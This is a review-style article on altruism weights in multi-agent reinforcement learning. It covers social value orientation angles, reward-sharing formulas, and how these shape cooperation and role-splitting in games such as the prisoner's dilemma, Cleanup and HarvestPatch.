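# Learned and varied altruism weights in populations of reinforcement learning agents

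## Altruism weights and the games in which they are tested

An altruism weight is a number that sets how much a learning agent counts other agents' rewards alongside its own. An agent with a weight of zero learns to increase only its own reward, while one with a high weight learns behaviour that benefits its partners, sometimes by giving up some of its own reward. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, use these weights to get cooperation in situations where selfish learners all end up with bad results. Most early studies used one hand-picked weight for every agent. Later studies let the weights differ between agents or change during training.

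### Learning agents and the prisoner's dilemma

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy, now usually a neural network, turns observations into probabilities of actions. Training shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward over time, with later rewards counting less than earlier ones. Extrinsic reward comes from the environment itself, before any adjustment for social preferences. Effective reward is what the agent trains on, after its altruism weight is applied.

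When several agents learn in one environment, the problem each agent has to solve changes as the others learn. How much trouble this causes depends on how far their interests align. In Go, one player's gain is the other's loss, while in the card game Hanabi all players share a single score. Mixed-motive games fall between these extremes, with interests that partly agree and partly conflict. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* that researchers had studied variety among agents at both extremes but had mostly neglected it in mixed-motive games.

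The prisoner's dilemma is the standard small example. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives the row player's reward, then the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the partner does, so two selfish players both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) explain that if learning agents treat each other as part of the environment and settle on fixed strategies, those strategies form an equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one.

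Players in the prisoner's dilemma have two motives to defect. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, call them greed (defecting against a cooperator pays 3 rather than 2) and fear (defecting against a defector pays 1 rather than 0). In the stag hunt, the only motive is fear. Hunting together pays best, but a lone hunter does badly, so a player who doubts the other will hunt forages for a small, safe reward. The two equilibria are everyone hunting and everyone foraging. In chicken, the only motive is greed. A player does best by defecting against a cooperator but would rather cooperate than have both defect, so in each equilibrium one player defects and the other cooperates.

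### The given table and the effective one

The social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut developed interdependence theory to explain how people's outcomes depend on one another. McKee and colleagues adopted its distinction between "given" and "effective" payoff tables. The rules of a game set the given table, but a player acts on the effective table, which is the given table transformed by the player's feelings about the other player's outcome.

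The transformation is easy to carry out for the row player of the prisoner's dilemma above.

| Outcome | Own reward only | Own plus partner's | Partner's only | Own minus partner's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Row cooperates, column defects | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Row defects, column cooperates | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Whatever the partner does, cooperating is better in the second and third columns of numbers, and defecting is better in the first and last. A player who values both rewards equally no longer faces a dilemma, though the environment's rewards have not changed.

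More altruism does not always help. Kelley and Thibaut noted that in a number of games, when one person acts for the other's benefit, the other does better by following the given payoffs than by returning the favour. Two people who each insist that the other go first through a door have this problem. This early observation suggests that a group might benefit from unequal weights.

Social value orientation (SVO) expresses the preference as an angle. On a plane with one's own reward on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical, the angle gives the direction in which a person would most like to move. At 0° only one's own reward matters, at 45° both count equally, and at 90° only the other's matters. Negative angles are competitive, and the last column of the table corresponds to −45°. For angles below 90°, the tangent gives the weight on the other's reward relative to one's own.

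Psychologists measure the angle in people by asking them to divide money. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) describes a method in which a person makes six choices, each along a scale of possible splits with a stranger. One scale runs from 50 for oneself and 100 for the stranger to 100 for oneself and 50 for the stranger. The average amounts kept and given, each measured from a midpoint of 50, determine the angle. The method classes a person as altruistic above 57.15°, prosocial from 22.45° to 57.15°, individualistic from −12.04° to 22.45°, and competitive below −12.04°. These boundaries result from the particular six scales used and have no wider significance.

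Across three measures and 56 participants, about 59% scored as prosocial, 35% as individualistic and 3% as competitive. A separate group of 100 people took the test and then played a prisoner's dilemma once, for money. Those with higher angles cooperated more, but the correlation was only 0.24, so the angle accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in their choices. In an artificial agent, the experimenter sets the angle, which directly shapes what the agent learns.

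### The recurring test games

A one-shot payoff table leaves out most of what makes cooperation hard to learn. In a richer environment, an agent must learn how to cooperate, over hundreds of steps, before it can decide whether to. A sequential social dilemma is a mixed-motive game played over many steps, in which cooperating and defecting are courses of behaviour. Hughes and colleagues define it as a game in which a group of cooperators earns more per head than a group of defectors, and more than a cooperator earns among defectors, but fear, greed or both tempt individuals to defect.

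*Cleanup* is a public goods game on a grid, usually with five players who each see only the part of the map around them. Players get a reward of 1 for each apple they collect from an orchard. Waste builds up in a nearby river and slows the growth of apples, stopping it completely once pollution reaches a certain level. Each episode starts just past that level, so no apples grow until a player leaves the orchard to clean the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and the apples that grow as a result go to whoever is near them.

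In *Harvest*, players instead need to show restraint. New apples appear only near existing ones, and faster where there are more of them. In Hughes and colleagues' version, the chance of regrowth at each step is 0.05 with three or more apples close by, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one and zero with none. Picking quickly brings immediate reward but can leave bare ground for the rest of the episode. In both games, a player can also fire a beam that takes 50 reward from another player and 1 from the player who fires it, so punishment is possible but very wasteful.

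McKee and colleagues used *HarvestPatch*, which divides the apples into separate patches. Each patch regrows independently and dies permanently when an agent takes its last apple, even if other patches still have apples. An observer can therefore easily spot selfishness by counting the last apples each agent takes.

Nobody can write out the payoff table of such a game by hand, so Hughes and colleagues checked that Cleanup and Harvest are dilemmas by training agents under constraints and estimating the payoffs. In Cleanup, they took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples where they were sparse. They then compared what cooperators and defectors earned for each number of cooperators in the group, and found that the payoffs fit the definition of a dilemma.

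*Coins* is a smaller game in which two players move around a grid collecting coins, each of which matches one player's colour. Taking any coin earns a player 1 point, but taking one of the partner's colour also deducts 2 points from the partner. If both players take every coin they can, their scores average about zero, whereas both gain points if they take only their own colour.

The "in the matrix" games come from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test games from the AI company DeepMind. Two players walk around a map collecting tokens, each of which stands for one option in a payoff table, such as cooperating or defecting. When one player hits the other with a beam, the game treats the mix of tokens each is carrying as that player's strategy and uses the table to calculate both players' rewards. In the repeated versions, they then start collecting again. Changing the table turns the same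 map into a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or chicken. A player who watches what the partner picks up can react before the game calculates the rewards.

### Measuring how a group does

The usual score is collective return, the sum of all players' extrinsic rewards in an episode. It does not include anything an altruistic agent gains only through its effective reward. It also does not measure how evenly rewards are distributed, so five players with 20 apples each score the same as one player with 100 and four with none.

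Equality fills that gap. It is one minus the Gini coefficient, the economists' measure of inequality. For N players with returns R₁ to R_N,

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ).

The equality score is 1 when all players receive the same positive return. If one player out of five takes everything, the score is 0.2, and this minimum approaches zero as the group grows. The formula only makes sense when returns are positive. In games with heavy fines, a group's total return can fall to zero or below, and equality scores from such groups mean little.

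The price of anarchy describes a game more than any particular play of it. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) takes the definition from algorithmic game theory: the total cost to all players at the worst equilibrium, divided by the lowest possible total cost. A value of 1 means that the players as a group lose nothing by acting in their own interest. Suppose each reward in the prisoner's dilemma above is 3 minus the years a player spends in prison. Mutual defection then means four years in prison in total and mutual cooperation two, so the price of anarchy is 2. The ratio depends on where the cost scale starts. Adding a year to every sentence lowers it to 1.5, although the players face the same choice. The ratio is also very hard to compute in large games, because it requires finding both the best possible outcome and the worst equilibrium, so *D3C* uses an estimated upper bound.

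### Weights fixed by hand

Peysakhovich and Lerer gave the weight a clear early test in the stag hunt. In their basic version, two players who hunt together get 2 each, a forager always gets 1, and a lone hunter gets less, say −2. A selfish player should then hunt only if it thinks the probability that its partner will hunt is above 3/4. For a player that counts the partner's reward equally with its own, the threshold falls to 3/8, because it also counts the partner's loss from hunting alone. A wider range of starting beliefs therefore leads to the equilibrium in which both hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that making just one player sufficiently prosocial can be enough to have this effect, and that it can raise that player's own long-run reward.

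The experiments used only two settings, selfish and equal weighting, and left out higher weights because an agent that values its partner above itself may accept a loss larger than the partner's gain. With five players, the results were less consistent. One prosocial agent at the centre of a star-shaped network could change the outcome for everyone, but when all five were connected to each other, even many prosocial agents sometimes made no difference.

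Hughes and colleagues borrowed a different preference, inequity aversion, from behavioural economics. Their agents lose reward for earning less than others (a crude model of envy) or more (guilt). These weights are related to the altruism weight but apply to differences between rewards. After trying many values, they got the strongest results with weights of 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt. Guilt helped in Cleanup, but only when most of the group had it. Envy helped in Harvest, where a single envious agent could police the other four, although fines took away a great deal of reward.

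OpenAI Five, the largest system of the period, also had an altruism weight. It controlled a team of five heroes in the video game Dota 2 and beat the world champions in April 2019. A setting called "team spirit" determined how much of each hero's reward came from its own actions and how much from the team's average. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) raised it from 0.3 to 1.0 over the course of training. OpenAI (2018), describing an earlier snapshot of the system, gave the range as 0 to 1. The goal was full sharing, since only the team can win. But an agent rewarded for a teammate's good move has trouble working out which of its own actions helped, so a low setting gave each hero clearer feedback on its own actions while it was still learning to fight.

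The developers adjusted such settings when progress stalled. The run was too expensive for them to test each setting separately, and they did not claim to have found the best values. In a second, shorter run they raised team spirit only from 0.3 to 0.8, and the new system matched the old one's skill before the planned rise to 1.0. So the final value was evidently not critical, at least for reaching that level of play.

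In all this work, a person had to know or guess the right weight. McKee and colleagues compared the practice of giving every agent the same weight, which produces a homogeneous population, to the economist's "representative agent", a single average person who stands in for a whole society. Hughes and colleagues tried mixed groups, and found that the mix also had to be set correctly.

Researchers have since tried four other ways to set altruism weights. The first is to draw a different weight for each agent before training and keep it fixed, which makes the population heterogeneous. McKee and colleagues did this with groups of 30. The second is to let weights evolve, so that successful agents pass theirs on with small mutations. The third is to have a learning rule adjust the weights during training, either by following a gradient or by changing a weight slightly and moving it back if results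 get worse. Gemp and colleagues built both versions. The fourth is to redraw the weights at the start of every episode, so that a single policy must handle many different preferences, including its own.

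## How a weight changes an agent's reward and the game it plays

Several formulas can turn an angle into a reward, so two research teams can both train agents at 45° and end up with agents that have different objectives. The formula determines how much an agent will give up for others, and whether an angle that works in one study is meaningful in another. For the simplest formula, a little algebra gives the angles at which behaviour should change in a small game.

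### Three reward formulas

McKee and colleagues treated the angle as a target. At each step, an agent compares its own reward r with r̄, the mean reward of the other players. The arctangent of r̄/r is the reward angle, which describes how the rewards are actually split. The agent loses reward in proportion to the gap between this angle and its target θ:

U = r − w · |θ − arctan(r̄ / r)|

The number w sets how much the gap matters. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a linear mix instead:

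r̂ = r cos θ + r̄ sin θ

Suppose an agent at 45° earns 3 while the others earn 1 on average, and w is 0.2. In radians, the target is 0.785 and the reward angle is arctan(1/3) = 0.322. Multiplying the gap of 0.464 by w gives a penalty of 0.093, so the agent's effective reward under the target-angle formula is 2.91. Under the linear mix it is (3 + 1) × 0.707 = 2.83. The two results are close in this example but diverge when the rewards change.

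| Own reward | Others' mean | Target angle | Linear mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| 30 | 10 | 29.91 | 28.28 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.91 | 8.49 |

In the second row, all rewards are ten times larger. The linear mix also grows tenfold, but the target-angle penalty stays at 0.093 because it depends only on the ratio of the rewards. The penalty is therefore 3% of the agent's reward in the first row and 0.3% in the second. In the last two rows, the others' mean rises from 3 to 9 without reducing the agent's own reward. This doubles the linear agent's effective reward but leaves the target-angle agent worse off, because the split has moved past its target.

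The formulas also differ at the ends of the scale. At 0°, a linear agent is purely selfish, while a target-angle agent loses a little reward whenever the others earn anything, which makes it mildly competitive. At 90°, a linear agent places no value on its own reward, but a target-angle agent still receives all of its own reward, minus a penalty that cannot exceed 0.31 per step when w is 0.2 and no reward is negative. An apple is worth 1, so the penalty must last at least four steps to outweigh an apple.

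It can last that long because McKee and colleagues smoothed rewards over time before calculating the angle. Without smoothing, if two agents took turns eating apples, the reward angle would be 0° or 90° at every apple and never 45°, even if they split the apples equally overall. The linear mix needs no smoothing, and Madhushani and colleagues used none, because its effective rewards add up over an episode to the same mix of the agents' total rewards.

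A third approach redistributes the rewards themselves. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, describe a matrix in which the entry tᵢⱼ is the share of player i's reward that goes to player j, and tᵢᵢ is the share player i keeps. Player j ends up with

r′ⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢⱼ rᵢ

Each row sums to 1, so players divide exactly what they earn and the group's total does not change. If two players earn 3 and 1 and each gives half to the other, both end up with 2. Under the linear mix at 45°, both would have an effective reward of 2.83, for a total of 5.66, which is more than the 4 they earned.

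When a transfer matrix gives part of one player's reward to another, the recipient gains a reason to help the giver. If player 1 gives half its reward to player 2 and gets nothing back, player 2 benefits when player 1 does well, but player 1 still gains only from its own earnings. A player's concern for others therefore depends on their rows of the matrix, which set how much they give it, and not on its own row. Players can also give different shares to different recipients. In an example from Willis and colleagues, three players form a ring, and cooperating lowers a player's reward by 1 and raises the next player's by 3. If players split what they give equally between the other two, each can keep at most 3/5 of its reward before defecting becomes attractive. If each gives only to the player whose choice affects its reward, it can keep up to 3/4. Gemp and colleagues had agents learn such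 a matrix during training.

### Converting one weight into another

Reward sharing can be converted to the linear mix when every player keeps the same share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Each player then receives s times its own reward plus (1 − s) times the others' mean reward. This equals the linear mix with tan θ = (1 − s)/s, up to a scale factor. The scale factor does not change which behaviour is best, but it can affect training by changing the size of the reward relative to other terms, such as an exploration bonus.

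The target-angle formula has no such conversion, because its preference weakens as rewards grow. McKee and colleagues also set w differently in each game, choosing 0.2 for HarvestPatch and 0.1 for Cleanup because these values gave the highest collective return in trial populations of 20 agents, all at 90°. They then used the same values for every other angle, so w was tuned only for agents at 90°. Because w is higher in HarvestPatch, an agent at 60° has a stronger preference there than in Cleanup.

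What an angle means also depends on group size, because the linear mix uses the average of the other players' rewards. At 45° in a group of five, an agent weights each other player's reward a quarter as much as its own. To count everyone equally in a group of n, it must put 1/n of the total weight on its own reward. That corresponds to 45° for two players, 76.0° for five and 80.5° for seven, so an angle that looks extremely altruistic in a pair may be only impartial in a larger group.

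### Where behaviour changes in three small games

Madhushani and colleagues used three of Melting Pot's "in the matrix" games, with these payoffs to the row player:

| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperates, partner defects | Defects, partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Consider a single round under the linear mix. When cooperating costs a player something and helps its partner, the player does better by cooperating if

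tan θ > (cost to the player) / (gain to the partner)

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a defector lowers a player's own payoff by 1 (from 1 to 0) and raises the partner's by 4 (from 1 to 5). Cooperating is better when tan θ exceeds 1/4, so θ must be above about 14.0°. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the player's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 3, so θ must be above about 33.7°.

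Fear, the motive to defect against a defector, therefore disappears before greed, the motive to defect against a cooperator. Between the angles at which they disappear, the best reply to a defector is to cooperate and the best reply to a cooperator is to defect, as in Chicken. Raising both players' weights a little turns a game with one bad equilibrium into a game with two unequal ones, in which one player cooperates and the other defects.

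| Game | Defection always better | Best choice depends on the partner | Cooperation always better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | below 14.0° | 14.0° to 33.7° | above 33.7° |
| Chicken | below −21.8° | −21.8° to 63.4° | above 63.4° |
| Stag hunt | below −26.6° | −26.6° to 90° | never |

If the partner in Chicken cooperates, a player who cooperates instead of defecting lowers its own reward by 2 and raises the partner's by only 1. A player will therefore always cooperate only if it weights the partner's reward more than twice as much as its own.

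In the stag hunt, a player who hunts alone gives up 2 without helping its partner, who gets 2 either way. Hunting alone is therefore not worthwhile at any angle below 90°, and both equilibria remain. The weight changes how confident a player must be that its partner will hunt, as in Peysakhovich and Lerer's version. With these payoffs, hunting is better when the probability that the partner hunts is above 1 / (2 + 2 tan θ), which is 1/2 for a selfish player, 1/4 at 45° and about 0.11 at 75°.

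Madhushani and colleagues trained agents at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is always better at −15° and 0°, and cooperation is always better at 60° and 75°. The stag hunt has two equilibria at all four angles, so the angle alone does not predict what an agent will learn.

Players start each round with one token of each kind, so they never play a pure strategy, but the thresholds still hold because the reward is linear in each player's mix. A bigger limitation is that the calculation covers one round, while an episode contains many. If a partner can retaliate in the next round, cooperation may be the better choice even for a selfish player. Willis and colleagues point out that backward induction from the last round removes this effect when the number of rounds is fixed. Melting Pot episodes, however, last at least 1,000 steps and then have a 10% chance of ending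 after every 100, so players do not know which round is the last. The thresholds are therefore best read as the angles at which cooperation no longer depends on the threat of retaliation.

### Pairs with unequal weights

With the same payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, an altruist and a selfish player together earn more than two selfish players but less than two altruists. Two players at 45° both cooperate and earn 6 in total. When a 45° player is paired with a selfish one, it cooperates and is exploited, and the pair earns 5. Two selfish players earn 2.

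| Game | Two cooperators | One of each | Two defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Chicken | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 2 | 4 |

In Chicken, the total reward is highest, at 7, when one player gives way and the other does not. Two players at 75° both give way and earn a total of 6. A player at 75° and a selfish partner earn 7 because their weights determine who gives way, although the selfish player gets 5 of the 7. Two selfish players could also earn 7 if they had a way to assign the roles. Without one, each gives way half the time in the symmetric equilibrium, for an average total of 5. In the stag hunt, the worst outcome is for the players to choose different actions. Variety in weights therefore helps when a group needs its members to act differently, and can hurt when it needs them all to act the same way.

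Willis and colleagues count altruism as enough to resolve a dilemma only when cooperating is best whatever the others do. In Melting Pot's Chicken, meeting that standard lowers the group's total reward from 7 to 6. Their definition of a social dilemma excludes such games because it requires every additional cooperator to raise the total. It also excludes Melting Pot's stag hunt, where a lone cooperator lowers the total from 4 to 2.

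Krzysztof Apt and Guido Schäfer proposed a weaker standard in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011). They add a multiple α of the group's total to each player's payoff and look for the smallest α at which some equilibrium gives the best possible total. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) defines a game's altruism level the same way. For the prisoner's dilemma above, α is 2, which corresponds to the same 33.7°. For Chicken and the stag hunt it is 0, because selfish players already have an equilibrium with the best total, though they may lack a way to reach it.

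### Measuring the threshold in longer games

Games such as Cleanup have no payoff table, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measured the threshold by training agents. They first trained selfish agents, starting with one player and adding more until there were seven. They then lowered the share of reward each agent kept, in stages of 9,000 episodes, to find the largest share at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best they saw. Starting with selfish agents makes the test demanding, because the weight must be high enough to move them out of a bad equilibrium.

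In Commons Harvest, a version of Harvest with separate apple patches, the group's total averaged 295 when agents kept 33% of their reward and 540 when they kept 29%. The threshold for this increase is between about 63° and 67° on the angle scale, which means each agent had to count every other agent's reward between a third and two fifths as much as its own. In Cleanup, the estimated threshold was between 25% and 29%, or about 67° to 72°. The difference between the games is uncertain because, with five runs per setting, the test separated 29% from 25% in Cleanup at p = 0.06, which meets the 0.1 cutoff that Willis and colleagues used but not the usual 0.05.

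These angles are well above 33.7°, but they come from groups of seven, where an impartial agent's angle is 80.5°. Agents could therefore cooperate while still favouring themselves. Groups that started with agents that had only ever played alone learned to cooperate at a slightly higher level of self-interest, though more slowly. In both games, training at the measured threshold gave better results than full sharing. Willis and colleagues suggest that agents learn more easily which of their actions matter when more of the reward is their own.

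A third game, Externality Mushrooms, was not a dilemma under their definition. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the total, and the five-player group did best with one defector. This result fits Madhushani and colleagues' earlier description of the game as similar to Chicken.

### Adding fairness to altruism

A linear agent at 45° is indifferent between a split of 3 and 1, a split of 2 and 2, and a split of 4 and 0. It cares about the sum and not about who receives it. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, proposed a formula that distinguishes between them. The paper went online in July 2026 but has the header of a 2022 conference, so the work may be several years old. For two players with positive rewards, the formula is

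u = (α · own^ρ + (1 − α) · other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on the agent's own reward and ρ controls fairness. At ρ = 1 the formula is a linear mix. As ρ falls, uneven splits lose value. With α = 0.5, a split of 2 and 2 is worth 2 at any ρ, while a split of 3 and 1 is worth 2 at ρ = 1, about 1.79 at ρ = 0.2, and close to 1, the smaller share, when ρ is very negative. The agents apply the formula to expected future rewards because two players seldom receive rewards at the same moment.

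In a two-player version of Cleanup where half of all cleaning attempts failed, these agents earned a combined reward of 0.31 per step, compared with 0.18 for agents trained on the average of both rewards and 0.12 for selfish agents. These agents both cleaned regularly in nine of ten runs, whereas in all ten runs with averaged rewards, one agent cleaned and the other collected apples.

The fair agents also had α set to 0.3, equivalent to about 67°, so this comparison changes both the altruism weight and the fairness setting. A separate test held α fixed and lowered ρ from 1 to −0.2. Rewards and cleaning became more even across agents, but the total amount of cleaning hardly changed, whereas more altruism had increased it. In Harvest, fairness made little difference until ρ reached −10, and the main comparison there used only one random seed. Nearly all the experiments had two players, so it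 is unclear how well the method works in larger groups.

### Seeing other agents' rewards

All these formulas need the other agents' rewards. A simulation can supply them. Outside a simulation, a reward is usually a private signal inside someone else's system, and competing carmakers, for instance, have no reason to share theirs. Transfer contracts don't require access to another agent's rewards, but Willis and colleagues note that these contracts require binding agreements and a currency that all players value equally.

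*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, October 2026) showed that agents can learn to cooperate without this input. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does. It then uses the same predictor on another agent's observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. These estimates replace the true rewards in a standard social preference. They can enter through the agent's reward or through the policy update, where they change how strongly training reinforces each action.

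The table compares selfish agents with two kinds of social agent. One kind uses an SVO angle, and the other values the average outcome of the other agents. The agent's reward includes the true rewards, and the policy update uses the estimates. Figures are averages over eight runs, with five agents in Cleanup and seven in Commons Harvest.

| Agents | Cleanup, total | Cleanup, poorest agent | Commons Harvest, total | Commons Harvest, poorest agent |
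|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5.4 | 211 | 27.9 |
| SVO, true rewards | 1,405 | 5.3 | 744 | 3.2 |
| SVO, estimates | 1,205 | 83.7 | 213 | 24.4 |
| Others' average, true rewards | 1,530 | 0.0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Others' average, estimates | 1,286 | 83.1 | 416 | 8.5 |

In Cleanup, groups of agents using estimates produced most of what the other groups did and left their poorest member much better off. The estimates alone do not explain the fairer result, because when agents that valued the other agents' average used the same kind of estimates in the reward, the total was 1,512 and the poorest agent again got nothing. The result seems to depend more on where the estimates are used than on whether they are exact.

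In Commons Harvest, SVO agents that used estimated rewards did no better than selfish agents. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's poor predictions in that game, where the large beam penalty dominates what the model learns.

Mohamed and colleagues use another version of the social value orientation (SVO) angle. They count an agent's own outcome once in full and again inside the SVO term, so a nominal 60° with a strength of 5 gives others' outcomes about 1.24 times the weight of the agent's own, or 51° on the linear scale. The policy update also applies these weights to scores that training has rescaled. They warn that the numbers are not comparable even between their own two methods.

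The method still requires agents to see what others observe and do during training, and the estimates match the true rewards only if everyone values the same events equally. In one test, two of five Cleanup agents valued apples twice as much as the other three did. The estimating agents could not detect this, but it put them at little disadvantage to agents with access to the true rewards, because those agents did not give more apples to those two either.

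## Populations whose weights are sampled before training

McKee and colleagues compared mixed populations, whose angles they drew at random before training, with uniform ones, in which every agent had the same angle. In Cleanup, the best mixed populations earned more than three times as much reward as the best uniform ones and divided it far more evenly. But the two kinds of population also had different average angles, so the experiment does not show that variety was the cause. Traffic theorists have compared uniform and mixed altruism at the same average, and on simple road networks their results favour uniform altruism.

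### Thirty agents, five at a time

Each population had 30 agents, each with its own neural network. For every episode, the training system picked five agents at random and put them into a game of 1,000 steps, with 100 games running in parallel. Agents therefore kept meeting new combinations of partners from their own population.

For both HarvestPatch and Cleanup, McKee and colleagues trained 12 uniform populations, four each at 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations per game, drawing the 30 angles in each from a normal distribution. They used five means, from 15° to 75°, and four standard deviations, from 5.6° to 11.3°, with four random seeds for each combination. All angles stayed between 0° and 90°, so no agent was competitive. Every agent used the target-angle formula, which subtracts more reward the further the actual split is from the agent's target.

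The spread within a population is modest. With a mean of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°, about two thirds of the agents have angles between 67.5° and 82.5°. Even at the largest standard deviation, fewer than one agent in 200 would fall below 45°, where agents put their own reward first. A mixed population with a mean of 75° therefore consists almost entirely of strong or very strong altruists.

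### Collective return and equality

The table gives the averages at the end of training.

| Population | HarvestPatch, return | HarvestPatch, equality | Cleanup, return | Cleanup, equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
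| Mixed, mean 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

These returns appear to be totals for all 30 agents, because dividing them by 30 gives figures close to McKee and colleagues' median returns per agent. If so, a member of a mixed 75° population in Cleanup earned about 65 apples per episode, compared with an average of 19 among uniform altruists.

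Selfish agents started with negative returns because they kept firing the punishment beam at each other. They soon learned to stop, but they did not learn to clean the river or to spare the last apples in a patch. In Cleanup, populations with an average of 45° or less earned almost nothing, and their equality scores mean little with returns so close to zero. Returns in the mixed populations at 60° varied widely, with a mean of 318.5 and a standard deviation of 335.0, so some of these populations evidently solved the problem while others did not.

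In HarvestPatch, uniform altruists earned the most, a third more than the mixed populations at 75°. But their equality score was only 0.29, the score a population would get if 29% of its members shared all the apples equally and the rest got none.

### Why uniform altruists split into roles

When all agents prefer that others get the reward, they cannot all satisfy that preference, because some of them have to eat the apples. McKee and colleagues found that most agents in these populations worked for the others, while a smaller number specialised in collecting the apples this work produced. The collectors acted against their own social preference, although the formula still rewarded them for every apple. Agents in uniform populations kept the same roles regardless of their partners in a given episode, which is a handicap when groups form at random. If nine of 30 agents were pure collectors,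 about one in seven groups of five would contain no collector.

The formula itself favours this split among uniform altruists. Suppose five agents with a target of 90° all collect equally. Each has a reward angle of 45°, so each misses its target by 45°, for a total of 225°. If only one agent collects, it misses by 90°, but the other four hit their target exactly because they earn nothing while someone else earns something. The group's total falls to 90°. Any single agent can also reduce its own penalty by stopping, as long as others continue to collect.

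Wei and colleagues found a similar split with a different formula. They trained pairs of agents in Cleanup, varying the altruism weight and keeping the fairness setting fixed. More altruism at first made the agents share the cleaning more evenly, but when they cared almost only about their partner's reward, both the work and the rewards became much less equal. So the problem can occur without the target-angle formula or a large population. In a harder version of the game, selfish pairs also ended up with one cleaner and one free rider in all ten runs, so altruism is not the only cause of a split.

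### Median return

McKee and colleagues then compared populations by the return of the median agent, which is low when a few agents take most of the reward. They treated the median return as a sign of how general the learned policies were, since an agent that can only serve or only collect will often do badly. They did not test the agents with partners from outside their population.

Mixed populations had higher median returns than uniform populations in both games. The median return averaged 27.8 for mixed populations and 15.8 for uniform ones in HarvestPatch (t(13.7) = 4.21, p < 0.001), and 14.4 and 4.2 in Cleanup (t(35.9) = 2.43, p = 0.020).

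Each test pools populations with very different average angles. Two thirds of the uniform populations were at 0° or 45°, where agents hardly cooperate, and the rest were at 90°, where they split into roles. In Cleanup, the 48 mixed populations with means of 15°, 30° and 45° earned almost nothing. The whole advantage in that game came from the 32 with means of 60° and 75°, and McKee and colleagues trained no uniform populations at those two angles. Choosing different angles for either group could have changed the result.

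### Who cleans and who holds back

Within a mixed population, an agent's angle predicted its behaviour. McKee and colleagues picked one successful population from each of the two games and recorded 100 episodes, each with five randomly chosen members. In both populations, the angles had a mean of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°.

In Cleanup, agents with higher angles removed more pollution (slope 1.68, p = 0.001). If the slope is per degree, an agent at 82.5° cleaned about 25 more units of pollution per episode than one at 67.5°. Agents with higher angles also left for the river earlier, while apples were still in view (slope 0.028, p < 0.001). A group that waits until the orchard is bare loses the apples that could have grown in the meantime.

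In HarvestPatch, an abstention score measured whether an agent left the last apple in a patch alone. The score was 1 if the agent never ate such an apple before the final step, and lower the earlier it ate one. The score rose with the angle (slope 0.0065, p = 0.006), by about 0.1 over the same 15° range. Agents with higher angles also kept further away from the others (p = 0.016). This distance protects the apples, since several agents in one patch can quickly strip it.

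The angles also affected how rewards were split. Agents with higher targets tended to have higher reward angles, with slopes of 1.51 in HarvestPatch and 2.08 in Cleanup. Overall, agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets specified.

Because the angles were random, these correlations are good evidence that the angle affects what an agent learns. They also suggest that differences in angle could lead agents to take different roles here, as they do in Chicken, with the most altruistic agents cleaning and the less altruistic collecting. But both populations were among the successful ones, and there was no uniform population at 75° to compare them with. The same groups might have done just as well if their agents had all had the same angle.

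### Average angle or spread

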